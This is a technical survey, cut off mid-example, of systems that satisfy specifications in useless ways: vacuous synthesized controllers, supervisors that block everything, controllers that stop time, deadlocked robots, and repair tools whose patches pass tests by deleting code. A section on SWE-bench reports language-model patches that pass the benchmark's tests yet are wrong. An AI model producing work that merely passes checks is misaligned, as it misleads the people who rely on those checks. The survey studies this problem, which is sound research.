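A designer can find this problem before building anything by asking whether any trace satisfies both rules and contains a start. A defect like this, which can be found from the specification alone, is called inherent vacuity. According to *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, it was not clear how to define or check vacuity without a system meant to satisfy the formulas. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* defines and checks inherent vacuity for the restricted form of specification that many robot controllers use. It covers several types, including vacuous elements of a specification and vacuous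 values of a variable, and detects them by reducing the problem to whether some trace satisfies a temporal formula.

*Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) uses "vacuous" for a milder defect, a requirement that the other requirements already imply. In one example program with integer variables, the requirement that x eventually exceeds 10,000 follows from the rest. Such a requirement does not harm the result, but it makes the synthesis game larger than necessary. Recognizing it early lets the tool simplify the game.

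### Synthesis that demands witnesses

A synthesizer may return a vacuous solution even when a sensible one exists, because both satisfy the specification. If the tool looks for the smallest system, it may even favour vacuous solutions, because a system that ignores its inputs needs less memory. For example, the alternating two-client arbiter has only two states, the fewest that can satisfy the rules. It gives each client infinitely many grants regardless of requests, so the requests don't affect whether it meets the specification.

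In *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017), Bloem, Chockler and colleagues build the vacuity test into synthesis. They conjecture that a system that satisfies its specification non-vacuously is likely to be closer to what the user intended. They require every run to satisfy the specification and, for each strengthening of the specification, at least one run to violate the strengthening. For the transfer rule, a transfer must start in some run, and d must eventually stay off in some run, possibly the same one.

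Linear temporal logic cannot express this requirement, because its formulas apply to all runs and the requirement is that some run exists. The tool therefore must handle both kinds of condition together. It uses bounded synthesis, which fixes the number of states and uses a constraint solver to find the outputs and transitions.

1. As in model checking, the tool builds an automaton that accepts the traces that break the specification.
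2. The solver gives a number to every reachable combination of a system state and an automaton state. The number may never fall from one step to the next, and it must rise whenever the automaton leaves an accepting state. Since the numbers have an upper limit, no run can pass through accepting states forever, so no run breaks the specification.
3. For each witness, the tool builds an automaton that accepts the traces it is looking for. The solver marks one endless path through the combined behaviour and numbers it so that the number must fall at every step until the path reaches an accepting state. The path therefore reaches accepting states again and again, and the witness exists.
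4. The solver looks for one system that meets all these constraints. If it finds none, the user can allow more states.

The tool can also compare systems that are all non-vacuous. One system is less vacuous than another if it produces a witness on every input sequence where the other does, and on at least one more. For the two-client arbiter, the tool first returned the alternating system, then another two-state system that keeps granting the bus to the same client until the other one asks. With four states, it found an arbiter that stops granting when the requests stop, which is probably what most designers had in mind. According to *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems*, the user decides when the system reflects their intent.

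A best system does not always exist. Suppose an arbiter must always grant the bus to at least one of two clients, even when neither requests it. One solution gives the idle bus to the first client and another gives it to the second. Each has witnesses that the other lacks, so the order ranks neither above the other.

Another specification requires that if a request stays on forever, a grant must eventually come. An arbiter that waits ten steps before granting can avoid the grant if the request drops in that time, and each such run counts as a witness. Each extra step of waiting adds more witnesses, so a slower arbiter always scores better, and only the limit on the number of states stops the series of improvements. Low vacuity is a stand-in for the designer's intent, and a tool that optimizes for it hard enough can move away from that intent.

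### Experiments and running times

Bloem, Chockler and colleagues tested whether their tool could make up for missing requirements. They took complete specifications of three two-client arbiters, deleted some of the requirements, ran non-vacuous synthesis on what was left, and checked the result against the full specification. They could not test directly whether the tool gets closer to what users want, partly because nobody in industry was specifying real systems for synthesis.

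- The "next" arbiter must grant at the next step if and only if the client asks. The tool reached a system that satisfied the full specification after three rounds of improvement.
- The "full" arbiter must eventually answer every request and never grant without need. They deleted the rules against needless grants, and the tool needed four rounds.
- The "Pnueli" arbiter must keep a grant on for as long as the request is on. The reduced specification let it turn a grant on and never turn it off. One round was enough.

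All three attempts succeeded, though the resulting systems differed from those the tool built from the full specifications, and the authors stress that success is not guaranteed. I think this shows only that the idea can work. The test covered just three small arbiters, and the rules missing from their specifications, which forbid needless grants, are the kind that a preference for witnesses tends to restore. A missing deadline, for instance, would be a harder test, since the order just described can reward delay.

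The same authors later measured the cost on 164 published specifications. With a limit of an hour, 70 of them defeated both ordinary and non-vacuous synthesis, and 9 were unrealizable. The other 85 divide as follows:

| Non-vacuous synthesis compared with ordinary synthesis | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 times faster | 3 |
| Up to 2 times slower | 24 |
| 2 to 3 times slower | 11 |
| 3 to 17 times slower | 23 |
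| 20 to 1,000 times slower | 21 |
| No answer within the limit | 3 |

The median slowdown is between 3 and 17 times, and for about a quarter of the specifications the slowdown is at least 20 times. Most of the extra time goes to the constraint solver. These figures are for a single non-vacuous system, and each further round of improvement adds variables to a problem whose solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

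### Useless systems that pass the test

The first limit of vacuity checks is that they pass the controller that copies one block and then idles forever. They require only one run that triggers the rule, and the single transfer provides it. A designer can add a stronger requirement, for example that from every state the controller reaches, some sequence of inputs leads to another transfer, but has to think of it first.

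Vacuity checks have the same limit with systems that break their assumptions. A check would catch the arbiter from the previous section that never grants. The arbiter makes its assumptions fail on every run, so its specification would still hold with the guarantee replaced by "false". A system can pass the check if it makes its assumptions fail on some input sequences and behaves well on others.

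A second limit is that the test can only replace parts of the formula. Suppose the controller starts a transfer whenever the processor requests one and turns on d a step later, without copying any data. As long as the processor sometimes stops requesting transfers, both s and d affect the verdict, and every witness looks like a normal transfer. The rule has no symbol for the data, so no replacement can reveal that the data was never copied.

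Some methods deal with omissions by expecting the specification to determine the exact behaviour of every signal. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes this as one side of a trade-off between abstraction and detail. A specification that detailed is not much easier to get right than the design itself, and it would help with the fake transfers only if the signals included the contents of memory.

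## Controllers that stand still, block everything or stop time

Many of the most important requirements are prohibitions: a robot must never hit a person, and two trains must never share a stretch of track. Wherever standing still is safe, a system that does nothing satisfies them. Standing still isn't always safe, since an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a tank overflows if its controller leaves the inlet open. The vacuity test doesn't catch a system that does nothing, because a prohibition has no trigger. Let c mean "there is a collision". A parked robot satisfies G ¬c, but no system satisfies the rule with c replaced by "true", so c affects the verdict and the robot passes the test.

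Here is an example with numbers. A cart carries parcels between two halls, with one parcel on each trip in either direction. A trip takes ten steps, and the cart crosses a public walkway in the fifth. Pedestrians are on the walkway during the first five steps of every twenty. The rule is that the cart and the pedestrians are never on the walkway together. These are the results over 1,000 steps:

| Controller | Steps that break the rule | Parcels delivered |
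|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 |
| Never waits | 50 | 100 |
| Waits until the walkway is clear | 0 | 99 |

The careful controller waits one step on its first trip, and after that the walkway is always clear when it crosses. Both the careful controller and the idle one satisfy the rule. A tool that looks for the smallest system would return the idle one.

### Supervisors that disable everything

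Control engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they began to synthesize supervisors for factories. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), treat a factory as a source of events, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it, breaking down or returning from repair. A supervisor can disable some events, called controllable, but not others, such as breakdowns. It watches the events and, after each one, chooses which controllable events to permit next.

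A supervisor of this kind can only disable events. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) write in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that disabling every controllable event could often solve the formal problem trivially. The founders of the theory therefore also required the supervisor to be maximally permissive, meaning that it leaves the factory as much freedom as the specification allows.

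The theory also requires supervisors to be nonblocking. The designer marks certain states as completed tasks, and from any state the factory can reach under supervision, it must still be possible to complete a task. If the cart's only marked state is "parcel delivered", a supervisor that never lets it start is blocking. But a supervisor that prevents all movement can be nonblocking if the starting state is marked. In an example from Ramadge and Wonham, a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms, and a supervisor can close every door but one. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. A supervisor that closes every door it can meets both conditions, because the remaining door does not lead out of either starting room and the animals never leave. Only the requirement to allow as much movement as possible rules this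 out. The supervisor that Ramadge and Wonham compute lets either animal leave its room, then confines the other to its own.

Maximal permissiveness works as a requirement because there is always a single best answer. A set of event sequences is controllable if, whenever the factory has followed a sequence in the set and an uncontrollable event can come next, the longer sequence is also in the set. The union of two controllable sets is controllable too, because any sequence in the union lies in one of the two sets, and uncontrollable events keep it there. The union of all controllable sets within the specification is therefore the largest one, and the best supervisor permits exactly the sequences in it. For a factory model with m states and a specification with n, the algorithm finds this set in at most m × n rounds. The set may be empty, in which case no supervisor can enforce the specification.

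However, a supervisor can permit useful work without ensuring that it happens. In the maze, the best supervisor allows the cat to wander forever while the mouse stays locked in its room.

The guarantee of a single best answer can also fail when the supervisor can't see every event. Suppose two machines must never both start, and the supervisor can prevent either from starting but can't see whether it has started. It can safely permit the first machine or the second, but not both, and neither choice is better. Wonham and colleagues say that asking for a supervisor that merely can't be improved is not much help, since designers would have no idea where such a solution lies among the others. Researchers have since found a stricter condition, relative observability, that restores a unique best answer, but only among the supervisors that meet it.

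A similar difficulty arises for processes that run forever, where a maximally permissive supervisor may not exist. If a machine must eventually stop, for example, a supervisor has to limit the number of steps it runs, and a supervisor that allowed one more step would always be more permissive. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) covers this setting and also requires that the supervisor never prevent the factory from meeting its own liveness condition, much as Majumdar and colleagues do for robots.

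Several supervisors can also block a factory together when none of them does so alone. Engineers divide control among supervisors because models grow quickly. Ten machines with five states each already give about ten million combinations. Suppose a task needs events a and b in either order. One supervisor permits b only after a, and another permits a only after b. The task can finish under either supervisor alone, but under both, neither event can ever happen. Ramadge and Wonham give a condition that rules this out. Whenever two supervisors both permit a partial sequence, they must also both permit some completed task that begins with it. Checking this for a large system can take as much computation as building one supervisor for everything. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes modelling rules under which the models of the factory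 and its requirements already form a nonblocking and maximally permissive supervisor, so engineers can skip the computation.

### Controllers that stop the clock

A controller can formally satisfy a specification with deadlines by preventing the deadline from arriving. In *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003) study games in which the controller and its environment each propose an action and a delay in every round. The proposal with the shorter delay takes effect. A player may also propose to wait and do nothing.

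Suppose the controller has to stay in a safe region, and the environment can force it out only after four seconds. The controller proposes to wait for one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. Its delays are always shorter than the environment's, so they always take effect. They add up to two seconds, so the game goes on for infinitely many rounds without reaching four seconds. In the version that de Alfaro and colleagues give, the controller proposes a delay of zero each time. No physical controller can do either, so a synthesis tool that accepts such a strategy has produced a controller that nobody can build.

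A fair definition of winning has to prevent a controller from winning by stopping time, without penalizing a controller whose opponent stops time. De Alfaro and colleagues call a player blameless if it moves first only finitely many times. They compare their definition of winning with several earlier ones, and the table applies each to four possible plays, from the controller's point of view. "Time stops" means that the delays add up to a finite total. The first row is based only on the goal and is included for comparison.

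| The controller wins if... | Controller stops time, goal met | Environment stops time, goal met | Environment stops time, goal not met | Time goes on, controller blameless, goal not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the goal is met | win | win | loss | loss |
| the goal is met, and time goes on or the controller is blameless | loss | win | loss | loss |
| the goal is met and time goes on | loss | loss | loss | loss |
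| the goal is met and time goes on, or the controller is blameless | loss | win | win | win |
| the goal is met and time goes on, or time stops and the controller is blameless | loss | win | win | loss |

The last row is their definition. The second definition works for safety goals but is unfair when the controller has to reach a target, because the environment can stop time before it gets there. The third is unfair whenever the environment can stop time. Under the fourth, a controller can win without meeting its goal if the environment always moves first, and in some games both players can win. The fourth definition came from a setting that treats the two players differently, and de Alfaro and colleagues think it is appropriate there.

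Under their own definition, neither player wins if both propose zero delays forever, and from some states neither player has a winning strategy. They argue that this is unavoidable because winning such a play would be physically meaningless. In *Timed Parity Games*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu (2011) also set out to prevent players from winning by blocking time. This restriction does not rule out idleness. Time passes normally for a parked robot, so the robot still wins fairly if its only goal is to avoid collisions.

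### Robots that stop in front of obstacles

Many robots use a safety filter built on a control barrier function, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of a forbidden area. The filter limits how fast this number may fall, and the limit shrinks as the number does. In the simplest case, the number is the distance to a wall. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second from half a metre away, and it has to stop at the wall. At each instant, the filter replaces the ordinary controller's command with the closest command that respects the limit.

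Because the filter makes the smallest change at each instant, the robot can get stuck. If the target is directly behind a round obstacle, the ordinary controller commands the robot to go straight ahead. When the robot reaches the edge, the filter removes the forward motion and the robot stops. Moving sideways would eventually lead around the obstacle, but it differs more from the command than stopping does, so the robot stays where it is. Control theorists call such resting points undesirable equilibria, and *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) cites earlier work showing that filters of this type introduce them. The filters' safety guarantee still holds because it does not require the robot to reach the target.

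Mootz and Akhavian (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions with Audio Risk Awareness for Robot Safe Navigation*, measured how often this happens on a simulated construction site of 5.5 by 10 metres. They tested two filters, one that drew circles around the obstacles and one that drew ellipses stretched towards the target. On one course the robot drove in a straight line past two obstacles. On the other it visited six waypoints, and the obstacles grew whenever a detector picked up a jackhammer. Each filter ran 15 times on each course, with the obstacles shifted at random.

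| Course | Controller | Runs that reached the target | Average time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | no filter | 15 of 15 | 1.75 s |
| Two obstacles | circles | 7 of 15 | 0 s |
| Two obstacles | ellipses | 11 of 15 | 0 s |
| Six waypoints | no filter | 15 of 15 | 1.57 s |
| Six waypoints | circles | 5 of 15 | 0 s |
| Six waypoints | ellipses | 12 of 15 | 0 s |

With circles, the robot had no safety violations but reached its target in only 12 of 30 runs. The number of violations alone doesn't distinguish this filter from the one with ellipses, or either from a robot that never moves. The robot without a filter had the best arrival record, but it drove through obstacles.

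Mootz and Akhavian attribute the difference between the filters mainly to deadlock. The ellipses forbid more space but let the robot make progress along their edge. The numbers are small, and on the first course alone the difference between 7 and 11 could be due to chance. Mootz and Akhavian state that the filters eliminated violations in all trials, but the average times cover only the runs that reached the target. They also note that the formal guarantee weakens when obstacles grow, because the robot can suddenly end up inside a forbidden area.

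Deadlock also occurs on real machines. In a long hardware test in *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), where several vehicles had to avoid each other, it occurred with every barrier-function method tested. The remedy was a program that detects when two vehicles have kept similar headings for too long and makes them turn away from each other for 100 time steps. These commands also go through the safety filter. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) intervenes earlier, by checking before each movement whether two robots are approaching each other too symmetrically. If they are, it changes a robot's speed by the smallest amount that breaks the symmetry.

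Requiring robots always to keep moving would be a mistake. In the simulations of *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026), two robots approach a shared zone, and numerical preferences determine which one yields. If the robot with priority breaks down before the zone, the other one goes first. If it breaks down inside, the other robot correctly stops at the edge and stays there. A useful progress requirement therefore needs a condition, and so has the same problems as other conditional rules. If a car must leave any junction within ten seconds of entering it, a car that never enters one complies. A condition of this kind also allowed the robot in the maze to park in a corner despite its requirement to keep moving.

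### Scoring the systems that satisfy a rule

Designers can try to exclude each useless solution with another rule. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, give the formula that rules out needless grants by an arbiter:

(¬g W r) ∧ G(g → X(¬g W r))

A specification can forbid any grant before the first request and, after each grant, forbid another until there is a new request. One objection to such rules is that they are easy to forget, hard to get right, and often make the specification unrealizable. The "if and only if" rule from the beginning of this report failed in this way. Such rules also tie the designer to details that a clean specification would leave open.

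Their alternative is to keep the specification short and to score the systems that satisfy it. Each step earns a reward, the score of an endless run is its long-run average reward, and the score of a system is its score on the worst possible input. Their example requires a grant at the same step as each request or at the next one, and compares three arbiters under two rewards:

| Arbiter | Reward 1 for each step without a grant | Reward 1 for each step without a needless grant |
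|---|---|---|
| Always grants | 0 | 0 |
| Grants immediately, and only on request | 0 | 1 |
| Delays each grant when it can | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first column, the worst input comes from a client that requests constantly, which makes the prompt arbiter grant at every step and the slow one at every second step. In the second column, it comes from a client that never makes a request. Although the two rewards sound similar, the first gives the slow arbiter a higher score, while the second gives both arbiters the same score. A designer who wants promptness has to reward that too and specify how the rewards combine. Adding them lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other, while ranking them means that the second matters only where the first is tied.

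A badly chosen reward can favor idle controllers again. Suppose that each request needs only an eventual grant, and the arbiter is rewarded for each step without a grant. An arbiter that grants once every ten steps scores 0.9, and one that grants once every hundred steps scores 0.99. No arbiter with finite memory is best, and optimizing the score leads towards one that never grants. The 2009 paper concludes that asking for as few grants as possible may not be useful in this case, and suggests penalizing only needless grants. A best finite system always exists if the specification is a pure safety rule, but with liveness rules a tool may only be able to get as close to the best score as the user wants.

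The cart's designer can reward deliveries and give the safety rule priority. In the scoring scheme of Bloem and colleagues, a system that breaks the rule scores 0, and any other scores 1 plus its average reward. The cart that never waits scores 0, the idle cart scores 1 and the careful cart scores 1.1. But a finite delay doesn't change a long-run average, so a careful cart that stood still for a million steps before its first trip would also score 1.1.

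Scoring a system by its worst input causes a more serious problem. The careful cart scores 1.1 because the pedestrians keep to a timetable. If they may stay on the walkway as long as they like, the worst case is that they never leave. Then no safe cart can deliver anything, so every safe cart gets 1, and the idle cart scores as well as any other safe cart. Assuming that the pedestrians always leave eventually doesn't help, because they could stay longer each time and push the average down to zero. The designer needs a numerical limit on how long they stay. In their 2014 comparison of methods, Bloem and colleagues likewise say that scoring does not directly solve the problem of assumptions. The 2009 paper mentions the alternative of scoring a system by its average result over a given distribution of inputs. The idle cart would then score lower than the careful one, but the designer would have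 to know how often people cross.

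## Program repair and synthesis: code that passes and is wrong

The formulas in the previous sections apply to every run of a system. Most software has no such formula, but it often has a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the outputs the program should produce. The suite works as a partial formal specification, because it doesn't specify what the program should do on other inputs.

Suppose a user wants a function that squares a number and gives a synthesis tool one example, that 2 becomes 4. Adding 2, doubling and squaring all fit. A second example, that 3 becomes 9, rules out the first two, but not 5n − 6 or a program that stores the two answers and returns 0 for everything else. A program that stores the answers exists for any finite list of examples, so no such list can guarantee that the tool finds the right function.

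Automated program repair works from the same kind of specification. A repair tool starts with a program that fails at least one test and searches for a change, called a patch, after which the program passes them all. GenProg, a well-known tool for programs in C, searches as follows:

1. It runs the tests and notes which statements the failing tests execute. It concentrates its changes on those.
2. It creates random variants of the program by deleting statements or copying in statements from elsewhere in the same program. The idea is that a programmer who got something wrong in one place has probably got it right in another.
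3. It runs the tests on every variant, scores each one by the tests it passes, and uses the scores to choose which variants to combine and change further.
4. It stops when a variant passes every test, or when it runs out of time.

Generate-and-validate systems propose changes to a program and then test them. GenProg, RSRepair and AE are all systems of this kind, and the latter two differ from GenProg mainly in how they search. RSRepair tries single random changes, and AE goes through candidates in a fixed order.

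A patch is plausible if the patched program passes all the given tests, and correct if the program also does what its developers wanted. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers before 2015 mostly counted plausible patches and seldom measured correctness.

### The GenProg patches, re-examined

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs, such as the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) recompiled the programs with the 414 patches behind this result and compared their outputs on the test inputs with the correct outputs. GenProg had accepted 304 patches that were not even plausible, because each produced at least one wrong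 output.

The checking set-up was at fault. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and not that it had produced the right image. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. A bad patch could therefore crash the script that was supposed to catch it, and GenProg ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash. By the paper's count, libtiff accounts for 137 of the implausible patches and PHP for 167, which makes up all 304. (Another sentence in the paper gives 138 for PHP, which doesn't fit the total.)

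Of the 110 plausible patches, only 5 were correct, and they covered 2 defects. The other 105 met the specification but were wrong. Two of the researchers were building rival repair tools, which could have biased their judgement. For each incorrect patch, they wrote a new test that the patched program fails and the developers' own version passes, so anyone can check the verdict.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting a statement or block of code, or inserting a single return or exit. Qi and colleagues explain that often one test triggers a bug in a feature that no other test uses, so removing the feature makes the failing test pass and breaks no other test. In libtiff, a safety check against integer overflow fired when it should not have. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code. Another defect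 was an overcautious check against writing past the end of a buffer, and the patches removed that check too. These programs resemble the parked robot in the previous section, which avoided collisions by doing nothing, except that here only the badly tested part of the program stops working.

Stronger tests stopped GenProg from returning bad patches but did not lead it to good ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the checking set-up, added their new tests and reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced incorrect patches. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of which passed the tests but were wrong. After they added tests against these as well, GenProg produced no patches at all. One reason may be that most of the correct patches were never among its candidates, as *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) also suggests. Another is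 that most of the defects had only one failing test. The original program then scores just one point below a finished repair, so no intermediate scores can guide the search, which is close to random.

### Kali, a tool that only deletes

If GenProg's patches mostly deleted code, a tool that only deleted code should do about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, called Kali. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be related to the defect, takes the top 500, and tries three kinds of change on each: forcing a condition to be always true or always false, inserting a return before the statement, and removing the statement. It accepts the first change that passes all the tests. For each defect it patched, Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidates, compared with what seem to be tens of thousands for the earlier tools.

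| System | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The row for RSRepair covers only its first five patches for each defect. Kali did at least as well as the others on both counts, and in its three correct patches, deleting or bypassing code happened to be the right repair. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but think its patches are useful to developers because many point to the exact line that needs to change.

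The result has held up on other programs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports running Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third tool, on 224 bugs. The researchers analysed 42 plausible patches by hand and judged 8 to be undoubtedly correct. Only one person assessed each patch, so a few verdicts might change, but hardly enough to alter the overall result.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes two about GenProg. In the first, MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed and tests that checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In the second, the evaluation limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none. These anecdotes were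 included because they surprised people, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The outcomes were better than in the re-examination, because according to the collection, better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in every case.

### Patches that fail tests the tool never saw

Qi and colleagues judged patches one by one. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, borrowed a method from machine learning, where researchers train a model on some of the data and evaluate it on the rest. They gave the repair tool one test suite and evaluated its patches on a second, held-out suite. A patch that passes the first suite but fails part of the second overfits, meaning it fits the particular tests but not the general requirement.

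The programs came from an introductory C course with about 200 students and six assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two independent suites of 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment text. The other came from KLEE, a program that analyses code and generates inputs for it, and it exercised every branch of the instructor's solution. The students submitted 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others.

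Smith and colleagues ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) on all 778. They tested each tool with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the instructor's tests, using 20 random seeds each time, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool.

| | GenProg | RSRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with at least one plausible patch | 59.9% | 57.1% |
| Held-out tests passed by the median patch | 75.0% | 75.0% |
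| Held-out tests passed on average | 68.7% | 72.1% |

A repaired program that scores 75% on a suite of eight tests still fails two of them. The tools did better when they had more of the instructor's tests. Repair was riskiest for programs that already passed most of their tests, where the tools broke held-out tests at least as often as they fixed them.

Smith and colleagues then swapped the suites, giving the tools KLEE's tests and holding out the instructor's. The patches were much worse. KLEE's tests reach every branch of a correct solution, but tests that run all of a correct program's code can still miss the errors in a different, incorrect program.

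In one submission for the median assignment, the student's function returned nothing when the first number was the largest and the third was the median. GenProg patched it to return the third number in most cases where the second is smaller than the first. Only one of KLEE's six tests, the input 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first. The median of that input is the third number, so the patched program passes all six. But the program also returns the third number for 6, 2, 8 and for 8, 6, 2, and the median of both is 6. The student's version got both right, so the patch made the program worse.

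With another random seed, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number only in the cases that the student's checks did not cover. Smith and colleagues call this a reasonable solution but say that the student's checks for equal numbers, which the patch keeps, are incorrect. These checks are harmless, because when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. The second patch is correct for every input, but both patches passed KLEE's tests.

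GenProg can trim a patch to its essential changes, but trimmed patches overfitted as much as untrimmed ones. Choosing the output by a vote among several patches for the same bug did not significantly improve GenProg's results either.

The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final versions often failed held-out tests. Their median result was slightly better than the tools', but the difference was not statistically significant. Overfitting is therefore not limited to automated search, but the students were novices writing very short programs, and experienced developers might do better.

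### Other ways to judge and prevent bad patches

After 2015, researchers began to routinely check patches for correctness. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes the two usual methods. In one, a repair tool's developers inspect its patches and those of competing tools themselves, so they have an interest in the outcome. In the other, a program generates an independent test suite, as KLEE did for the student programs.

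Some tools also generate extra tests during repair to filter out bad patches. Each test needs an expected output, but a generator can produce only the input by itself. Smith and colleagues suggest that the unpatched program could sometimes supply the output. This would protect features that already work, but it would not help with inputs that trigger the bug, because the unpatched program's output for them is wrong.

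Some repair tools replace random edits with logical reasoning, turning the tests into constraints and synthesizing code that satisfies them. Le, Thung and colleagues studied such tools on the same student programs and on a second benchmark, and found that they also overfit. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) contains the more general claim that overfitting is unavoidable when tests are the only specification. This is surely right in principle, as the example of squaring shows. Some test suites are still better than others, and the choice of suite made a large difference in the student programs. A complete formal specification would close the gap that tests leave, and a later section covers language models that write code together with a machine-checked proof.

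### Compilers and undefined behaviour

An optimizing compiler also rewrites programs to satisfy a specification. It may replace a program with any faster one that behaves as the language standard requires. The C standard is written in prose, so it is not strictly a formal specification, but compilers apply it as though every sentence had one exact meaning.

The C standard leaves the behaviour of some operations undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. John Regehr, a computer scientist who works on compilers, explains in *Compilers and Termination Revisited* that a program that does this has no meaning as a whole, even if it never uses the sum. Like the specifications for arbiters, the standard imposes requirements on the compiler only if an assumption holds, in this case that the program performs no undefined operation.

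Compilers use the assumption to make programs faster, but this can remove code the programmer wanted. Suppose a programmer wants to check whether x + 100 is too large to store. On most processors such a sum wraps around to a negative number, so the programmer tests whether x + 100 is smaller than x. But for a signed integer, that can happen only after an overflow, which the compiler may assume never occurs. The compiler can therefore treat the test as always false and delete it, along with the code meant to run when it succeeds.

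*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) calls such code optimization-unstable. It describes a checker named Stack, which looks for code that a compiler could remove only by relying on undefined behaviour. Stack found such code in many systems, including the Linux kernel and the Postgres database, and some of the removed code was security checks. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that Stack had found, and each fix is evidence that they did not want what the standard allowed. According to University of Washington lecture slides on this work, the fault lies with neither the compiler, whose optimizations are legal, nor the standard, which allows anything to happen. That leaves the programmer, who had often written the check as a precaution.

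Another case depends on a sentence in the C standard that people interpret in two ways. In *C Compilers Disprove Fermat's Last Theorem*, Regehr describes a program he wrote to search for three whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 such that the cube of the first equals the sum of the cubes of the other two. If it finds them, it reports that it has disproved the theorem. No such numbers exist, so it should search forever. When he compiled it with the Intel and Sun compilers, it stopped and printed "Fermat's Last Theorem has been disproved." Open64 and the LLVM/Clang of the time gave the same result.

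The search function has two exits. One returns 1 when the search succeeds. The other comes after the loop, but the loop can end only through the first exit, so the compiler correctly marks the second as unreachable. Because the loop does nothing observable, such as printing, the compiler also assumes that it eventually ends and deletes it, leaving only the exit that returns 1. When Regehr added a line to an earlier version of the program to print the three numbers, the compilers produced code that ran the search and never finished.

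The largest sum is 2 billion, which fits in a 32-bit signed integer, so integer overflow plays no part here. The dispute is about a requirement that, "at program termination", the data in the program's output files must match what the original program would have written. If "termination" means the end of the original program, the requirement is vacuously satisfied, because the original never ends. If it means the end of the compiled program, the compiler has broken the rule, because the compiled program ended after writing a message that the original would never have written. Regehr prefers the second reading and considers the standard flawed for allowing both.

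Other languages are clearer. Java requires compilers to preserve infinite loops, while the draft of the next C++ standard let them assume that a loop like this one ends. Under that draft, a compiler could legitimately "disprove" the theorem. The difference matters mostly in embedded devices, where programmers use endless loops to halt a processor safely. One group compiled such software with LLVM and found that the processor went on to run random code. LLVM's developers considered this a bug and fixed it, but Regehr knew of no plans to change the other compilers.

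### Patches written by language models

Language models now write patches too, and they are usually evaluated with the same set-up as in 2012. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real problem report from a software project and counts the problem as solved if the patched program passes tests from that project. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines patches that passed.

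The study found, first, that the benchmark ran only the test files that developers had modified when they fixed the problem. A patch could therefore fail tests in the other files and still count as a solution, which led to a significant overestimate of how well the models perform. As with libtiff's exit codes, the fault is in the checking set-up, and running all the relevant tests would fix it.

The second problem lies in the tests themselves. To find plausible patches that are wrong, the study introduces PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which the model's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. Such a difference doesn't prove that the model's patch is wrong, because a problem report often leaves details open and the developers' choice may be only one of several acceptable ones. The study therefore assesses the correctness of the differing patches separately, and concludes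 that benchmarks need to filter out plausible but incorrect ones. It also calls for more attention to behaviour that a patch changes beyond the fix, whereas the typical bad patch from GenProg removed something. The generated test also helps developers review patches with such extra changes, because it shows a specific input on which the two versions behave differently.

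## Verified programs written by language models

In deductive verification, the programmer writes a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it. A machine checks the proof, which, unlike a test suite, covers every input the specification allows. Most studies of language models use Dafny, a research language built for verification; Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to the mainstream language Rust; or Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, for deductive verification.

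Here is a Dafny function that finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> m >= a[i]
{
  m := a[0];
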